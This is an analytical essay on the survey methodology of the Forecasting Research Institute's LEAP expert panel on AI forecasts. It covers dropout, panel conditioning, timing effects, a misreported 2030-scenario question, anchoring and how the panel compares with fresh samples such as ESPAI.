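Most of LEAP's early dropouts left after the first wave. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure seems too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second wave, and no more than 339 can have answered the first, so the fall was at most 18%. With either figure, most experts who returned for the second wave seem to have been willing to continue.

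The 264 people in the matched comparison are at least two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who answered the first wave. The comparison doesn't measure how the others' views changed. If a third of the original experts dropped out and their views had not moved, the average change for the whole group would be about 0.13 levels instead of 0.20. If they left because they thought the institute was taking hype too seriously, some may even have moved down.

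The institute can check part of this with data it already has, by publishing the average first-wave answer of the people who later left beside that of the people who stayed. If the two groups began with similar views, dropout is less worrying, though their views could still have diverged afterwards. A better test would be to offer the people who left good pay to answer only the repeated question.

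### Repeated questioning and new members

People who forecast AI every month may start to read more about it or take more care over their answers. Survey researchers call such effects panel conditioning. LEAP members can learn by comparing their forecasts with everyone else's after each wave and by seeing their own scores as questions resolve.

Spending 44 minutes a month working out reasons for their forecasts should make panel members better forecasters, but it also makes them less like the experts who never joined. Part of any change in the panel's views may therefore come from being on the panel. Seeing the group's results may also pull members' forecasts towards the middle, which would look like growing agreement in the profession.

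New recruits can help show whether conditioning caused a change in the panel's answers. Suppose the institute recruits 200 experts from the original lists and asks them the question about 2040 in their first wave. If they average 7.86 while the existing panel is at 8.06, the panel's apparent change may be entirely due to conditioning. If they also average about 8.06, experts outside the panel have probably changed their views too. The group of recruits needs to be large because the margin of error is wider for a difference between two groups than for a change within one.

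The panel will need new members because people leave and because those who became prominent in AI after 2025 were not on the lists. The institute should recruit replacements in the same way as the original members and record when each person joined. It can then publish an average for the whole panel, which describes current opinion, and a separate figure for change among people who answered both surveys.

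LEAP assigns experts to a profession by the employer they report when they enrol. If it updated these categories every year, a professor who joined an AI company would move from one group to another, which could change both groups' averages even if her views stayed the same. Comparisons over time should therefore use each person's original category.

### News while a wave is open

A wave usually stays open for three or four weeks, which is long enough for important news to come out. METR's result for the Mythos preview came out on 8 May 2026, three days before the eighth wave closed. The published median forecast for the year's longest time horizon therefore combines answers given in April, before the result was out, with later answers from people who could have known about it.

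Splitting the answers at 8 May would help, but it would not isolate the effect of the news, because people who answer late may be busier than those who answer at once and may hold different views. A better method is to invite a random half of the panel in the first week and the other half in the third. Any large difference between the halves would then probably come from events in between. The institute could also let early respondents revise their forecasts until the wave closes and save both versions.

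The ninth wave narrowly avoided this problem. One question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it would surely have changed some forecasts had it come before the survey closed.

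Monthly waves make it easy to repeat a question after an event like the government's order. The tenth wave opened four days after the order, and repeating the question then would have shown how much that one decision changed opinion.

### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

In the first wave, panelists answered a question about AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at most kinds of work. Panelists forecast what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, and the average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The 23% was misreported as the chance of rapid progress.

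The critic titotal pointed out that three different questions had become confused. The example below follows titotal's, with a panelist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance and that a panel of 57 will judge imperfectly:

| Question | What she expects of the panel | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Not relevant | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 36% |
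| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 49 people if progress is rapid, 11 if not | 35% |

The 36% is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2. The 35% is the average of the two possible votes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. (The post gives 13 people instead of 11, but its results fit 11. With 13, the share would be 37%.) The average is her best answer because the institute scores this question by squared error. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be the more likely vote, 11 out of 57, or 19%.

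Reversing the calculation shows how misleading the original wording could have been. If a panelist expected the same votes and answered, as asked, that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", she must have thought rapid progress was only about 6% likely. But if she misread the question and gave her own probability, she thought it was 23% likely. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said he misread it. The scenario descriptions took up more than three pages, and the institute's own staff had confused the questions, so others probably misread it too. The institute had also dropped a question about AI in schools because too many people misunderstood it.

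The institute corrected the paper and its announcement, though copies of the first version are still online. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the question itself. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a question about a vote can be scored but a direct question about progress cannot. He also argued that it is useful to ask a stubborn person, who will say "rapid" whatever happens, what his colleagues will conclude. He thought the mistake had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence.

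Karger is right about the main findings, since this was one question out of 18. His case for scoring is a reason to ask about the vote, but not to ask only about the vote. As titotal replied, someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or may think the panel will choose at random. The institute could have asked each panelist for her own probability, which is mostly what readers want, and then for the expected vote, which would be the only answer scored.

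The written reasons may still make some of the 2025 data usable. The institute could estimate how many people had misread the question by sorting the reasons by whether the writer discussed AI's progress or the panel's future opinion.

### Whether the slow scenario was slow

Yarrow Bouchard, the reader who first noticed the reporting mistake, also objected that the slow scenario already included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard put the chance of even the slow scenario's capabilities at well under one in a thousand.

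The worry is anchoring, where people's answers shift towards a figure or description they have been shown. A panelist who sees this scenario labelled "slow" may assume it is the least progress that informed people expect, and raise her own forecast. One of the paper's authors replied that the wording "best match" lets anyone who expects less progress choose the slow scenario. He added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

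His reply shows that sceptics had an option they could choose, but it doesn't address the worry that the label changed what people believed. Bouchard's comparison with Metaculus doesn't show that the label had this effect, because the Metaculus question has stricter conditions. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress, or by replacing "slow" and "rapid" with neutral letters.

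The scenarios matter more now that the institute uses such descriptions as conditions for other forecasts. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Anchoring is less of a problem here because panelists assume a scenario instead of judging how likely it is. But a forecast that assumes rapid progress can be scored only if someone decides that progress was rapid.

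### When a future panel can decide the outcome

Letting a panel decide is reasonable when the question matters and no published statistic can settle it. The team should hold the vote soon enough that the panel will still exist, and should set in advance who can vote, what text they will read and how large a majority is needed.

LEAP's scenario question does not clearly meet the first of these conditions. The institute has committed to at least three years of surveys from June 2025, but the vote is due in December 2030. Dropout could also decide the result. Suppose 40 of every 100 original members would choose "rapid" by then. If all 40 stay and half of the other 60 leave, "rapid" wins with 40 votes out of 70, or 57%. The institute could reduce this risk by weighting the votes so that the voters match the original panel in first-wave opinions as well as professions.

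A vote on artificial general intelligence is even harder. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that it exists. The median expert's date was 2050, when few of today's members are likely to be answering surveys. The institute's summary also describes the milestone in two ways. In the main text, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In a footnote, it must beat "top human performance" on most such work. A system could meet only one of these standards, so the voters would need a single definition.

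Panelists who vote on their own forecasts also have a reason to vote for what they predicted. One vote among 339 changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so cheating for a prize would hardly be worthwhile. A more likely problem is that people who have predicted rapid progress for five years will tend to see it. Outside judges avoid this because they need not have forecast anything. For the Millennium Prize question, the institute relies on five mathematicians who specialise in the problem. All five could be wrong, but they can examine a proof, which most of the panel could not do.

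### Choosing between a panel and fresh samples

LEAP's standard payments, before prizes and staff, come to about $59,000 per wave at the second wave's level of participation, or $710,000 for twelve waves. AI Impacts pays about $100,000 for a round with 2,000 respondents. Each expert's response to a LEAP wave costs more than three times as much but also takes about three times as long, so the two teams pay almost the same per minute of an expert's time. The panel is expensive mainly because its surveys are so frequent. A team that needs only one survey a year could run a panel of the same size for far less.

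A panel can measure change with fewer people. Let s be the standard deviation of individual answers, n the number of respondents in each round, and r the correlation between the same person's answers in two rounds. The standard error of the change in the average is

> fresh samples: s × √(2/n)
>
> same people: s × √(2(1 − r)/n)

If r is 0.7, a panel of 300 is as precise as fresh samples of 1,000 each round. If people's answers in one round don't help predict their answers in the next, r is zero and the panel has no advantage. These formulas cover only chance error, and a larger panel would not remove errors from dropout or conditioning.

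A large fresh sample is better for measuring what a whole profession thinks at one time. ESPAI's latest round has almost six times as many expert respondents as LEAP's second wave, and each round adds people who have only just started publishing. LEAP, however, covers economists, policy researchers and company staff, whom a survey of conference authors mostly misses. So far this breadth has made little difference to the averages. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professions, and few were statistically significant.

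The two designs would be more useful together if they shared a question. The institute could ask LEAP's computer scientists ESPAI's exact question about high-level machine intelligence each time AI Impacts runs a round. If both groups moved their dates earlier by a similar amount, neither a change in who answered, which would affect only ESPAI, nor monthly questioning, which would affect only LEAP, could explain both shifts.
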